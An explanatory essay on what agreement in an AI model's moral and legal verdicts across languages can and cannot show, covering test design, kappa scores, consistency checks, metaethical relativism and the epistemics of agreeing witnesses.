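# What cross-lingual agreement can and cannot certify about an AI system's normative judgment

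## What is a cross-lingual agreement test, and what is it meant to show?

In a cross-lingual agreement test, researchers ask an AI model the same question in several languages and compare the answers. They have run such tests with exam questions, political questionnaires and moral dilemmas. The results are hardest to interpret when the question calls for a normative judgment, meaning a verdict on what is right, permitted, just or lawful rather than a report of fact. Many such questions have no agreed right answers.

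A tester might ask a model in English, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Spanish whether an adult may refuse to support an elderly parent who neglected them as a child. If the model gives the same verdict each time, the tester has found cross-lingual agreement. The question suits the test because traditions differ over what children owe their parents. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) compared models' verdicts on moral dilemmas in English and Chinese. They predicted the verdicts better after splitting respect for authority into two dimensions, one for institutions and one for the family, the latter grounded in the Confucian idea of filial piety. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she first takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when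 it judged the story in English and sided with them when it judged the Chinese translation.

### Training, and the missing answer key

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of examples, much of it from the internet. In post-training, developers adjust the model's behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways of doing this with rewards. Developers can reward outputs that people prefer or, for tasks such as mathematics and programming, outputs that pass a correctness check. Some developers also train models on written principles. In January 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a long document of this kind that it calls a constitution. Claude uses the constitution to produce training material for later versions, including rankings of possible responses.

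No program can check whether it is morally acceptable for an adult to turn away a neglectful parent. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that open-ended answers often lack both a unique target and a rule-based checker. Evaluators therefore rely on human preferences or on models trained to imitate them. A model's answer about the parent thus depends on its training text, the people who rated its answers and the principles its developer wrote down.

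Human raters can replace an answer key as long as they can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives an example where this is difficult: a developer trains a model to work out, from hundreds of pages of records, which laws a company has broken. Checking the answer may take about as much work as producing it. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Its hardest form is superhuman supervision, where supervisors cannot tell for themselves whether the model's answer is right.

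*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed a partial way around this. Chess engines play far better than people, so no human can reliably certify an engine's evaluation of a single position. But any amateur knows that rotating a board with no pawns and no castling doesn't change the position's value. The engine Leela Chess Zero occasionally gave a board and its rotation very different values, and the team could tell that at least one value was wrong without knowing which. A test like this, which compares a model's answers to related questions without using the right answer to any of them, is called a consistency check. A cross-lingual agreement test is a consistency check in which the questions are translations of each other, and the formal theory of consistency checks describes what passing or failing implies.

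### Running the test

The tester first writes a question specific enough to have a clear verdict. In the parent question, "may" could refer to law or morals, and "support" could mean money or daily care. A model that read the question as legal in Chinese and moral in English could give opposite verdicts that don't conflict. So the tester might ask whether it is *morally permissible* for an adult *who can afford it* to refuse a parent *financial* support, and offer two answers, permissible and not permissible.

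Translators then translate the question into the other four languages. In every test of this kind, scoring alone cannot separate translation errors from the model's errors. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) encountered this problem when a human audit found mistranslated answer options in a professionally translated exam.

Next the tester asks the question several times in each language, because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) put the 62 statements of a political questionnaire to five models in English, Spanish and French. They ran four repetitions per language at a moderate temperature and sent every statement without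 conversation history, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. Li and colleagues asked once at temperature zero, which suppresses the randomness but also hides how close the model came to the opposite verdict.

Test designers also have to decide how much of the prompt to translate. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) studied models that grade other models' answers. They kept the grading instructions in English and changed only the language of the material being graded. This is sensible if the aim is good grading, but it is less suited to testing whether the verdict depends on language, because every version of the question contains the same English text. Li and colleagues also varied the language in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, separately from the language of the story.

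The model may answer the parent question with three paragraphs on forgiveness and self-protection. The tester has to reduce these to a verdict, usually by requiring the model to state one in a fixed format. If the tester asks several times in a language, the majority verdict can represent that language, although this hides whether the majority was narrow or unanimous. Refusals are harder to handle. Li and colleagues started with 847 dilemmas from an English-language forum and excluded every response without a usable two-way judgment. This left between 762 and 847 dilemmas in each condition, so the worst condition lost about a tenth. A model that answers in English and declines to answer in Arabic has arguably treated the two languages differently, but counting only the remaining verdicts leaves out that difference.

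### Two measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the share of language pairs whose verdicts match. Five languages make ten pairs. The verdicts below are invented; "yes" means permissible and "no" means not permissible.

| Is it permissible to... | English | Arabic | Chinese | Hindi | Spanish | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refuse to support a parent who neglected you? | yes | no | no | yes | yes | 4 of 10 |
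| refuse to support a parent who raised you well? | no | no | no | no | no | 10 of 10 |
| miss a dinner to take an injured stranger to hospital? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 10 of 10 |
| read a teenager's private messages? | yes | no | no | no | no | 6 of 10 |

On the question about the neglectful parent, the three languages with a "yes" answer form three matching pairs, and the two with a "no" answer form one. Across all four questions, 30 of 40 pairs match, or 75%.

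Some of those matches would turn up by luck. Of the 20 verdicts, 9 are "yes" and 11 are "no", so two verdicts drawn at random in those proportions would match with probability 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505. Kappa, a chance-corrected score, measures how far the observed agreement exceeds that figure, as a fraction of the most it could exceed it by:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.75 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.49

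A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Fu and Liu use Fleiss' kappa, which comes from studies of human raters, and treat each language as a rater. To compare two languages at a time, they use a related score, Cohen's kappa.

The correction matters most when a model gives the same verdict most of the time. Suppose a cautious model answers "no" in 18 of the 20 cells, and its two "yes" verdicts fall on different questions. Now 32 of 40 pairs match, which is 80%, higher than before. But chance alone would give 82%, so kappa is about −0.11. Similarly, in Fu and Liu's study, an older model, GPT-3.5, graded answers to reading questions in eleven languages. All the answers were correct, and it accepted 97.7% of them. Its kappa was only 0.14, even though those figures imply that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time.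 The few rejections mostly fell on different answers in different languages.

When the verdicts are closer to evenly split, percentage agreement and kappa tend to move together. Liu, Fan and Fu (2026), in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, had models check exam answers, half of them right and half wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 gave the same verdict as it had in English 97.8% of the time, and its kappa across 23 languages was 0.95. The figures for Qwen3.8-27B were 85.7% and 0.63. The percentages use English as the reference, since they count only pairs that include it. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, also examined disagreement pair by pair, which shows which languages disagree.

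Kappa can only be calculated over a batch of questions. For the question about the neglectful parent alone, a tester can report only that three languages gave one answer and two gave the other. If a model said "no" to every question in every language, 100% of the pairs would match, but kappa would be undefined because the formula would divide zero by zero.

### Reliability and validity

Suppose a bathroom scale adds three kilograms to everything. Someone who weighs 70 kilograms will read 73 every time they step on it, even if they carry it to another room. In measurement theory, the scale is reliable, because it gives the same reading each time, but not valid, because it does not measure what it is meant to measure. Trying it in more rooms would not reveal the error, because the scale adds three kilograms in all of them. A known weight would reveal it, and a second scale from a different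 maker might too.

Reliability still matters, because a scale that shows 68 and then 75 for the same person must have been wrong at least once. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) classes random errors, which scatter the readings, as a problem of reliability, and systematic errors, which push every reading the same way, as a problem of validity.

When a model is asked the same question in five languages, one set of learned associations may produce all five answers, or each answer may draw mainly on what the model learned from text in that language, such as Arabic text for the Arabic answer and Hindi text for the Hindi one. The first case is like weighing an object five times on one scale, and the second is like weighing it on five different scales. Much of the disagreement over the test's value is about which case is closer to the truth.

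Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, give a more extreme example than the faulty scale, a thermometer stuck at one reading, which passes every test of stability. They argue that a sound judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant facts alone and change it when an edit changes them. They tested seven AI judges on whether scientific claims overreached their evidence. Harmless rewording left the verdict unchanged about 94% of the time, but edits that human annotators agreed should change the verdict did so only 32% of the time. Family duty is a very different subject, but the same check can be used there. The first two rows of the table differ only in how the parent behaved, and if childhood neglect matters morally, ideally it would change at least some of the verdicts.

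Accuracy and consistency can also move in opposite directions. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports both for AI judges because a judge may be consistent but systematically wrong. On one set of exam questions, a method that raised accuracy from 56.2% to 58.5% lowered consistency (kappa) from 0.55 to 0.50. The researchers could measure accuracy because they had the correct answers.

### Four things agreement might certify

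Someone who sees five matching verdicts on the neglectful parent could draw any of four conclusions. The most modest is that the model did not answer at random. If each verdict were a fair coin toss, all five would match one time in sixteen, so one unanimous result is decent evidence against randomness and a long run of them is very strong evidence. A tester could learn nearly as much by asking repeatedly in English.

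A stronger conclusion is language-independence, meaning that the verdict does not change with the language of the question. The test checks this directly, at least for the languages and wording the tester chose. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that rephrasing or replacing the questionnaire changed the size of the shifts between languages, and sometimes even their direction.

A verdict is correct if it is right by the standard that applies to the question. For a legal question, that standard is the law of a particular place. For a moral question, philosophers dispute what the standard is, and some doubt that there is one. Stability does not establish correctness since, as Fu and Liu point out, judgments can also match because they are uniformly incorrect.

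Lastly, agreement might be taken to show that a model's verdicts fit the values of the people asking, but it can even be a sign of poor fit. If most Arabic speakers and most Spanish speakers hold opposite views about the neglectful parent, no single verdict fits both groups. People disagree about whether a model should adapt its answers, even in medicine, where doctors share a worldwide body of research. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States. The anthropologists favoured adaptation, while the medical professionals and the language-technology researchers were divided. Bui and colleagues also warn against inferring culture from language, since a question in Spanish may come from a physician in Madrid or a health worker in rural Oaxaca. Measuring fit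 requires reference judgments from the people concerned, such as those Farid and colleagues used, which native speakers of six languages supplied in their own languages.

How much correctness and fit differ depends on one's view of ethics. They are almost the same thing to someone who thinks moral truth is relative to a community. But someone who thinks a neglectful parent's claim, if any, is the same everywhere will expect the correct verdict to be unwelcome in some places.

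A tester who compares a model's answers only with one another has no answer known to be correct to check them against. But people take agreement among separate witnesses as a sign of truth, and a supervisor who cannot check an answer has good reason to hope that agreement across five languages can serve as similar evidence. Which of the four does agreement support: the absence of noise, language-independence, correctness, or fit with the people asking?

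## What follows logically when answers agree or disagree across languages?

Part of the answer follows from logic alone, as an example from sports forecasting shows. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a football World Cup. It should give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because no team can win the tournament without doing so. If the model gives Argentina only a 40% chance of getting through, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, and a person can see this without any expertise in football.

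The example comes from Fluri and colleagues, who turned this kind of reasoning into a general rule. P is a relation between questions that people can verify for themselves, such as "the first event cannot happen without the second". Q is the relation that must then hold between the true answers. For the rule to apply, true answers have to exist. A model *f* is consistent if its own answers obey the rule for all inputs x₁, x₂ and so on:

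P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

If P holds for the questions, then answers that are all true will satisfy Q. So if the model's answers don't satisfy Q, they cannot all be true.

In a cross-lingual test, P is "these texts are translations of one question" and Q is "the right verdicts are identical". When only two verdicts are possible, the argument also implies how many answers are wrong, depending on which verdict is right. In the invented results for the neglectful parent, three verdicts permitted the refusal and two forbade it, so two are wrong if the refusal is permissible and three are wrong if it isn't. Had all five verdicts matched, they would be either all right or all wrong, and the same would be true of fifty matching verdicts in fifty languages.

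All of this assumes that the question keeps its meaning in translation and that its right answer is the same in every language. In chess, the rules guarantee the equivalent of both assumptions, but for moral questions both are open to dispute.

### Chess boards and bail decisions

In their 2023 chess experiment, Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 positions without pawns, rotated and mirrored each one, and recorded the largest gap between the engine's evaluations of these equivalent positions. The evaluations run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The gap exceeded 0.05 in 20.2% of positions and 0.25 in 0.6%. In 0.09% it exceeded 0.5, which is half the distance from a draw to a win.

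How often the engine failed therefore depends on how large a gap between languages the tester allows. If the test has only two verdicts, even a tiny gap can count as a failure. For example, a model that puts "permissible" at 51% in Hindi and 49% in Arabic fails.

The team's bail experiment is closer to moral judgment, because people disagree about who should get bail and no rulebook settles it. The researchers took the records of 1,560 real suspects in the United States and wrote ten variants of each, with better or worse criminal records. They reasoned that a worse record should never improve a suspect's chances. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, broke this rule in 78 cases, or 5%. In one case, the model would have approved bail if the suspect had committed an additional crime. Only ten of the 78 were reversals between yes and no, and in the rest the model moved to or from "undecided".

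Earlier studies had asked whether the suspect would commit another crime within two years. Fluri and colleagues asked whether the suspect should be released on bail, to make the step from P to Q secure. They thought it unlikely but possible that, past some point, an extra crime lowers the true chance of reoffending, in which case a model that broke the rule might have been right. But they thought it plainly unfair to grant bail *because* of an extra crime.

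A tester can write a rule of the same kind for family duty. If an adult may refuse to support a parent who raised them well, then surely they may refuse to support one who neglected them. A model that permits the first refusal but forbids the second has made a mistake, and the tester can find it by testing only in English.

### What a pass leaves open

A single violation shows that a model has made an error, but no number of passes can show that it has made none. Fluri and colleagues compare their checks to ordinary software testing, where "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs".

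The number of failures a tester finds depends partly on which cases the tester chooses. When the team replaced random chess positions with an evolutionary algorithm that searched for positions where the engine contradicted itself, they found up to nine times as many failures. They saw a similar effect in law, where they trained a small language model to decide whether the facts of a case showed a breach of the European Convention on Human Rights, and then paraphrased one fact at a time. Rewording a random fact seldom changed the decision, but rewording the fact to which the model gave most weight reversed half of its findings that there had been no breach. A tester who translates a batch of stock dilemmas is sampling more or less at random, and may miss the one word that determines the verdict.

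Doing well on one consistency check doesn't guarantee doing well on another. When the team prompted GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question before forecasting, serious conflicts between its forecasts for an event and for the event's negation fell from 10.9% of cases to 2.9%. But serious conflicts between its answers to paraphrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Similarly, a model could give the same answers in five languages and still contradict itself within each of them.

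Passing these consistency tests does not prove that a judge's verdicts are right. A judge that answers "forbidden" to every question would give matching verdicts in all five languages. It would also obey the rule about good and neglectful parents, because it never permits anything. Yet it would forbid people to miss a dinner in order to take an injured stranger to hospital.

Other consistency checks would catch cruder versions of this judge. For example, a model that says "no" to everything will contradict itself by denying both that the refusal is permissible and that it is forbidden. But a model that always condemns, however the question is phrased, will pass that check. To expose it, the tester needs a question with an obvious answer, like the one about the stranger, or a pair of cases that clearly deserve different verdicts. Both require the tester to know some of the right answers, which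 a consistency check was supposed to make unnecessary.

On a particular subject, a real model can come close to forbidding everything. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o-mini questions from two international values surveys, in the languages the surveys had used in each country. The model rated how justifiable various acts were on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Its ratings for dodging fares, cheating on taxes, taking bribes and claiming benefits without entitlement were close to 1 almost everywhere and varied very little between countries. In most countries, the people surveyed were more lenient.

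Few people would say that the model was badly wrong about bribery, but agreement across languages cannot show how it reached its ratings. A model that weighed each act and found it wrong would produce these ratings, and so would a model with a fixed habit of condemning anything that sounds like rule-breaking. If the model had such a habit, it did not extend to every subject, since its ratings of political violence varied *more* between countries than people's did.

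Fluri and colleagues similarly found that GPT-3.5-turbo was far more consistent in the bail experiment than in forecasting. They thought this was probably because the model had only a few facts about each suspect, which made it easy to apply a simple rule. Simple rules mostly produce consistent decisions, whether or not they are legally sound.

Agreement across languages can still raise confidence in a verdict without proving it correct. How much it raises confidence is a question of probability, but any such estimate assumes that there is one right answer.

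### Does a moral question survive translation?

A "yes" in English and a "no" in Arabic conflict only if they answer the same question. Translators can check for errors, but philosophers raise the deeper question of whether moral words can mean the same thing in communities with very different moral standards. In *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, Merli (2020) traces one version of this debate to the British philosopher R. M. Hare. People who mean different things by a word don't really disagree when they apply it differently. So if "good" mainly described whatever a group approves of, groups with different enough standards could not disagree about what is good. Hare took this as a reason to reject that account of the word.

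Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, made a similar argument against a newer theory, drawn mainly from the philosophers Richard Boyd and David Brink. On this theory, moral words work like "water", which refers to H₂O because that is the stuff speakers have been dealing with all along, even when they knew no chemistry. Hilary Putnam had imagined a Twin Earth where a different liquid, XYZ, plays the same role. People there call it "water" too, but their word refers to XYZ. According to Boyd, "good" likewise refers to whatever natural property has guided people's use of the word over time.

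Horgan and Timmons then imagined Moral Twin Earth. They supposed that a consequentialist theory, which judges acts by their results, describes the property behind moral talk on Earth. On Moral Twin Earth, a deontological theory describes that property, and some acts are wrong even when their results are good. Boyd's theory then implies that "wrong" refers to different things on the two planets, as "water" does. When an Earthling calls an act wrong and a Twin Earthling calls it not wrong, they do not contradict each other because, as *Moral Kombat* points out, one speaker asserts one thing and the other denies something else.

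Horgan and Timmons think this can't be right. They consider another version of the story, in which the second group are Martians, and argue that humans and Martians who came to live and trade together would translate each other's moral words and debate with one another. In their view, a theory that treats this debate as a misunderstanding ties the meaning of moral words too closely to one group's standards. If they are right, "permissible" and a competent Arabic translation can have the same meaning even when the two communities would mostly disagree about what is permissible. That supports the first assumption behind the cross-lingual test.

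*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* defends Boyd against the argument by arguing that the story leaves out a condition of his theory, that a word refers to a property only if speakers' beliefs about that property tend to become more accurate over time. Jorn Sonderholm attacked the intuition that the two groups really disagree, and Horgan and Timmons defended it in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

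A tester working with real languages is in a better position than either side because millions of people speak both Arabic and English, while nobody speaks Twin English. Bilingual speakers can say whether a translated word carries the same force. And if different standards did bring different meanings, the problem would also arise within a single language. Horgan and Timmons cite a dispute between Putnam and Robert Nozick over whether the state may pay for welfare. Both had thought hard about it and still held what look like different basic standards. If that were enough to change the meaning of "wrong", they would have been talking past each other in English.

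The pattern of disagreement can help a tester decide whether a word or a verdict is at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) reports Donald Davidson's argument that if we translate a foreign word as "tree" and its speakers then seem to be wrong about trees again and again, the word probably means something else. By the same reasoning, a tester should suspect the word if a model's Arabic and English verdicts clash on almost every question that contains it, and suspect the verdicts if they clash on only two questions in a hundred. Davidson's critics reply that moral words may be more like "amusing" than "tree", and people can disagree indefinitely about what is amusing without any mistranslation.

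### Is there one right answer for every language?

Even a perfect translation secures only the first assumption. The second can still fail, as a distinction drawn by Horgan and Timmons shows. If one person says "the national president is a crook" and another says "the national president is not a crook", they may both be right, because they live in different countries. The words mean the same and translate easily, but the truth of each sentence depends on which country is meant, and the sentence doesn't state that. Horgan and Timmons call the view that moral claims work this way standard relativism, and say that most relativists about ethics hold some form of it.

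Moral universalists think that one set of basic standards applies to everyone, so they deny that a moral question is missing anything of this kind. On their view the second assumption looks safe, since translating a question into Hindi doesn't change the parent, the adult or the neglect. But universal standards can still give different results in different places. Harman (1978) points out in *What Is Moral Relativism?* that Jack ought to drive on the left in England and Mary on the right in France, although both may be following a single principle, to drive on the side that law and custom designate. He says customs about family responsibility can make the same sort of difference.

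In the case of the neglectful parent, a universalist could hold that an adult owes support where parents have no other income in old age, and owes none where a state pension covers their needs. The question includes no information about pensions. If a model answers the Arabic version as though the family lived in Cairo and the Spanish version as though it lived in Madrid, two opposite verdicts could both be right. The tester can prevent this by writing the place and the parent's circumstances into the question. If the verdicts still differ, a universalist should accept that at least one is wrong.

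Relativists may not accept it even then. Under what Harman calls meta-ethical relativism, two people can make conflicting judgments about the same case and both be fully correct. Harman compares morality to motion in a later note, *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*. An object moves only relative to something else, such as the ground or the sun. In the same way, an act is right or wrong only in relation to a moral framework, a set of demands that the people it applies to have strong reasons to follow. If Jack, whose framework is vegetarian, says that eating meat is wrong, and Jill, whose framework is not, says that it isn't, Harman counts both statements as true.

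Harman argues that someone can call both statements true without saying that eating meat is both wrong and not wrong, because the statements are relative. When Jack says "I am sick", his statement is true because Jack is sick, and someone else can agree that he spoke truly without being sick as well.

The reply works for Jack and Jill because each has a framework. It is less clear what to say about one model that answers "permissible" in English and "not permissible" in Arabic. Here it matters whose standards count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes agent relativism, which uses the standards of the person being judged, from the more common appraiser relativism, which uses the standards of the person making the judgment. For an agent relativist, once the question places the neglected adult in a particular community, that community's standards determine the right verdict,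 which is therefore the same in all five languages.

An appraiser relativist has to decide whose standards apply when a model answers. If they are the model's own, or those its developer wrote down, they presumably don't change when the user switches to Hindi, so even a relativist should expect a single verdict. The right answer can vary with the asker only if the model is supposed to judge by the asker's standards. Language is a poor guide to those standards, because people belong to a nation, a religion and a family at once, and the Encyclopedia notes that the values of these groups may conflict.

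So relativism breaks the second assumption only if the model is answering on the asker's behalf and the communities' standards conflict on the question. Some relativists think such conflicts have limits. Wong (2023), in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, argues that there are several true moralities but not an unlimited number. He contrasts traditions that put relationships and community first with traditions that put individual autonomy and rights first. In his view, both can be true moralities, but every true morality has to help people cooperate and keep their own motives coherent.

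According to the Encyclopedia, Wong argued in earlier work that any plausible morality must include some form of reciprocity, the return of good for good. If so, a relativist of this kind should doubt a verdict, in any language, that a well-off adult may abandon a parent who raised them lovingly. The case of the neglectful parent is harder because the adult received little good to return. A morality built around relationships might still require the adult to support that parent, while one built around autonomy might not.

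Some philosophers think that moral judgments are neither true nor false, for instance because they express attitudes. On that view, the framework of Fluri and colleagues wrongly assumes that a true answer exists. One could still object to a model that both approves and disapproves of the same act, since nobody can act on both attitudes, but the objection would not be that one of its answers is false.

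Law is simpler. Suppose one country requires adult children to support parents in need and another does not. Two people can then give opposite answers about whether refusing that support is legal, and both be right about their own country. When a legal question names no country, the language of the prompt may hint at which country's law applies, although a prompt in Spanish would still leave about twenty countries. Adding "under the law of Mexico" restores the second assumption, and even a moral relativist should then accept that at least one of two conflicting answers is wrong.

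That leaves questions with more than one acceptable answer, where the wording is crucial. Suppose that supporting the neglectful parent and refusing to support them are both morally acceptable. Then the only right answer to "is it permissible to refuse?" is yes, and a model that says "no" in Arabic is mistaken. But if the tester asks "should the adult pay or refuse?", either recommendation is acceptable, so a model that recommends paying in Arabic and refusing in Spanish has made no error. If the refusal is a borderline case of permissibility, even the question about permissibility has two defensible answers. Harman compares borderline cases to deciding whether a man with thinning hair is bald, where a person could be equally justified in saying either thing.

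The table applies these points to the neglectful parent and compares the 3–2 split in the invented results with a unanimous result, assuming accurate translations. Relativism here means the version that threatens the test, in which the asker's community sets the standard. For law, each verdict is taken to be about a country where that language is spoken.

| Case | Question put to the model | Verdicts split 3–2 | All five verdicts match |
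|---|---|---|---|
| Moral universalism, with the circumstances stated | Is it morally permissible to refuse support? | Two or three are wrong | None is wrong, or all five are |
| Moral relativism, where the communities' standards conflict | Is it morally permissible to refuse support? | Any number may be wrong, from none to five | At least one is wrong, and at most four |
| Law, where the countries' laws differ and the question names none | Is it legal to refuse support? | Any number may be wrong, from none to five | At least one is wrong, and at most four |
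| Several acceptable answers | Should the adult pay or refuse? | None is wrong | None is wrong |

### When agreement is the mistake

In the second and third rows, agreement, rather than disagreement, shows that an answer is wrong. Suppose that the right verdict is "permissible" for an English-speaking asker and "not permissible" for an Arabic-speaking one. The rule of Fluri and colleagues still applies, but Q now requires the two answers to *differ*. A model that gives both askers the same verdict breaks the rule and has answered one of them wrongly. A model that gives them different verdicts passes, but this again doesn't show that the verdicts are right, because the model may have swapped them.

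Vicario and colleagues argue that consistency between languages may be a sign of robustness or of distortion, depending on the kind of question. Differences between languages usually reveal a weakness in the model when the question has a correct answer that outsiders can check. But when a judgment comes from a particular society, consistent answers may mean that the model has missed something.

A tester cannot tell from the verdicts which row of the table applies. Accepting relativism doesn't by itself justify treating agreement as an error, because relative standards may still coincide on the question at hand. The tester also needs separate evidence that the communities' standards conflict, and surveys of what people believe can supply only part of it. The Encyclopedia points out that a society can be mistaken about what its own basic standards imply, much as a legislature can misread its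 constitution. A majority of Arabic speakers might condemn the refusal even though the principles they live by, fully thought through, would allow it.

Testers can avoid the dispute between universalists and relativists by naming the standard, as they would name the country in a legal question, but they are then asking what a tradition teaches. For example, they could ask whether *Confucian ethics* permits an adult to refuse support to a neglectful parent. If that question has an answer, it is the same in Hindi and Spanish, so universalists and relativists can both accept that at least one of two conflicting answers is wrong. But a model could answer correctly in every language, and the tester would still not know what it would tell someone who asked whether they may stop paying their father's rent.

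## How much should agreement among languages raise confidence?

If the question about the neglectful parent has the same right answer in every language, five matching verdicts are all right or all wrong. A court faces a similar problem when five witnesses tell the same story. How far it should believe them depends on how reliable each witness is and whether they all got the story from one source.

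### Juries, witnesses and newspapers

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, describes a case in which agreement should raise confidence. Voters choose between two options. Each has the same chance of choosing correctly, which is above one half, and they err independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. A majority of such voters is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time with five voters and 92% with eleven.

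Unanimity is stronger evidence than a bare majority. If five languages are each right 70% of the time and err independently, all five are right with probability 0.7⁵ and all wrong with probability 0.3⁵. The chance that a unanimous verdict is right is therefore

0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) = 0.1681 / (0.1681 + 0.0024) ≈ 0.99

By the same arithmetic, agreement makes a verdict less likely to be right when *p* is below one half. If five independent languages were each right only 30% of the time, about 99% of their unanimous verdicts would be wrong.

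Agreement among sources supports a claim only if the sources are at least partly independent. In section 265 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein compares checking a memory against itself to buying more copies of a newspaper to confirm the news in it. The copies would agree even if the news were false. When a tester puts one question to one model in five languages, the answers may likewise agree only because they come from the same source.

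Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), stressed two conditions for agreement among witnesses to support the truth of what they say: each report must carry some weight by itself, and the reports must be independent of one another given the truth. If independent witnesses are only guessing, five matching reports provide no evidence. The first condition is a problem for moral questions, because nobody knows how to check the 70% assumed in the example.

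In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann model an instrument that either tracks the truth or gives random readings, when the user doesn't know which. Matching readings then raise confidence in both the instrument and the hypothesis, since a random instrument would seldom repeat itself. They found that several readings from one instrument can sometimes support a hypothesis better than readings from several instruments. That is encouraging for a tester with only one AI model, but it depends on bad instruments giving scattered readings, and an instrument with a constant error, such as a bathroom scale that always adds three kilograms, gives matching ones.

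Bovens and Hartmann, and separately Olsson, also proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of reports is more likely to be true, other things being equal. Their results hold even for independent witnesses who are each somewhat reliable. This is partly because the value of agreement depends on what else the witnesses might have said. Five strangers choosing separately are much less likely to pick the same face out of a hundred photographs by luck than to all answer "no" to a yes/no question by luck.

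### If the model sometimes repeats itself

The cost of losing independence can be calculated. Suppose that on a fraction *c* of questions the model reaches one central verdict and repeats it in all five languages, and that on the rest its five answers are independent. Central verdicts are right 70% of the time, like the others, so the accuracy in any one language doesn't change. The chance that a unanimous verdict is right becomes

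[0.7*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.7⁵] / [*c* + (1 − *c*) × (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵)]

| Share of questions with one repeated verdict (*c*) | How often all five agree | Chance that a unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 74% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 71% |
| 1 | 100% | 70% |

Most of the loss in confidence occurs at low rates of repetition. Repetition on one question in ten cuts confidence from 99% to 87%, because five independent answers are seldom unanimous while a repeated answer always is. Repetition therefore accounts for 39% of the unanimous verdicts in that row.

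Agreement among more languages can justify even less confidence. With *c* still at 0.1, agreement among ten languages justifies 76% confidence, but agreement among twenty justifies only 70%, the same as one language. Twenty independent answers would almost never all agree, so when they do, the most likely explanation is that the model repeated one answer in every language.

The table also shows that a tester who sees more agreement may have less reason to trust it. All five languages agree on 17% of questions in the first row and 83% in the fourth, but a unanimous verdict is far more likely to be right in the first.

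### Shared errors, language-specific errors and noise

Real answers are rarely either pure repetition or wholly independent. For a question answered on a scale, such as how justifiable an act is from 1 to 10, a tester can think of each answer as a sum:

answer = right answer + shared error + language-specific error + sampling noise

The shared error is the same in every language. The language-specific error differs between languages and averages to zero over all the languages the model can use. Sampling noise changes each time the tester asks, even in the same language.

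Suppose the right rating for refusing to support the neglectful parent is 6, and the model has a shared error of −3. With small language-specific errors and no noise, its ratings in five languages might be 3.5, 2.5, 3.2, 2.8 and 3.0. If the shared error were zero, they would be 6.5, 5.5, 6.2, 5.8 and 6.0. The range is one point in both cases. Subtracting one language's rating from another's cancels both the right rating and the shared error, and every measure of spread is built from such differences. The spread across languages therefore carries no information about the shared error.

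Averaging has the same limit. If a tester samples *L* languages and asks *K* times in each, the expected squared error of the average rating is

*b*² + *σ*²(language) / *L* + *σ*²(noise) / (*L* × *K*)

where *b* is the shared error and each *σ*² is the variance of one of the other parts. More repetitions shrink the last term and more languages shrink the last two, but neither reduces *b*². If a model learned its view of family duty mainly from one culture's writing, that view would sit in *b*.

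Comparison can expose the other two parts, provided the tester keeps them apart. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a study of AI agents that use software tools, compares a model's agreement with itself within one language and across languages. Taking a majority vote over five attempts raised agreement across languages by about 0.05 and agreement within a language by 0.07 to 0.08, so the vote had mainly removed noise. But noise doesn't explain all the disagreement across languages. When *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) sampled 32 answers per language to each maths problem, the model agreed with itself more within a language than across languages.

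Some errors that appear to be language-specific are caused by mistranslation. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found a maths problem whose English version charges 60% of the price for every second glass, while the German version charges 60% for every additional glass. A model that solves both versions correctly will give different answers.

A few languages may also share errors that a model doesn't make in others. *SWORD* (2026) tested models on factual statements, some deliberately distorted. The distorted statements that a model judged correctly tended to overlap more between languages of the same family, although Gemini 2.5 Flash showed little of this pattern. A tester who already uses Spanish may therefore learn less by adding Portuguese and Italian than by adding Korean.

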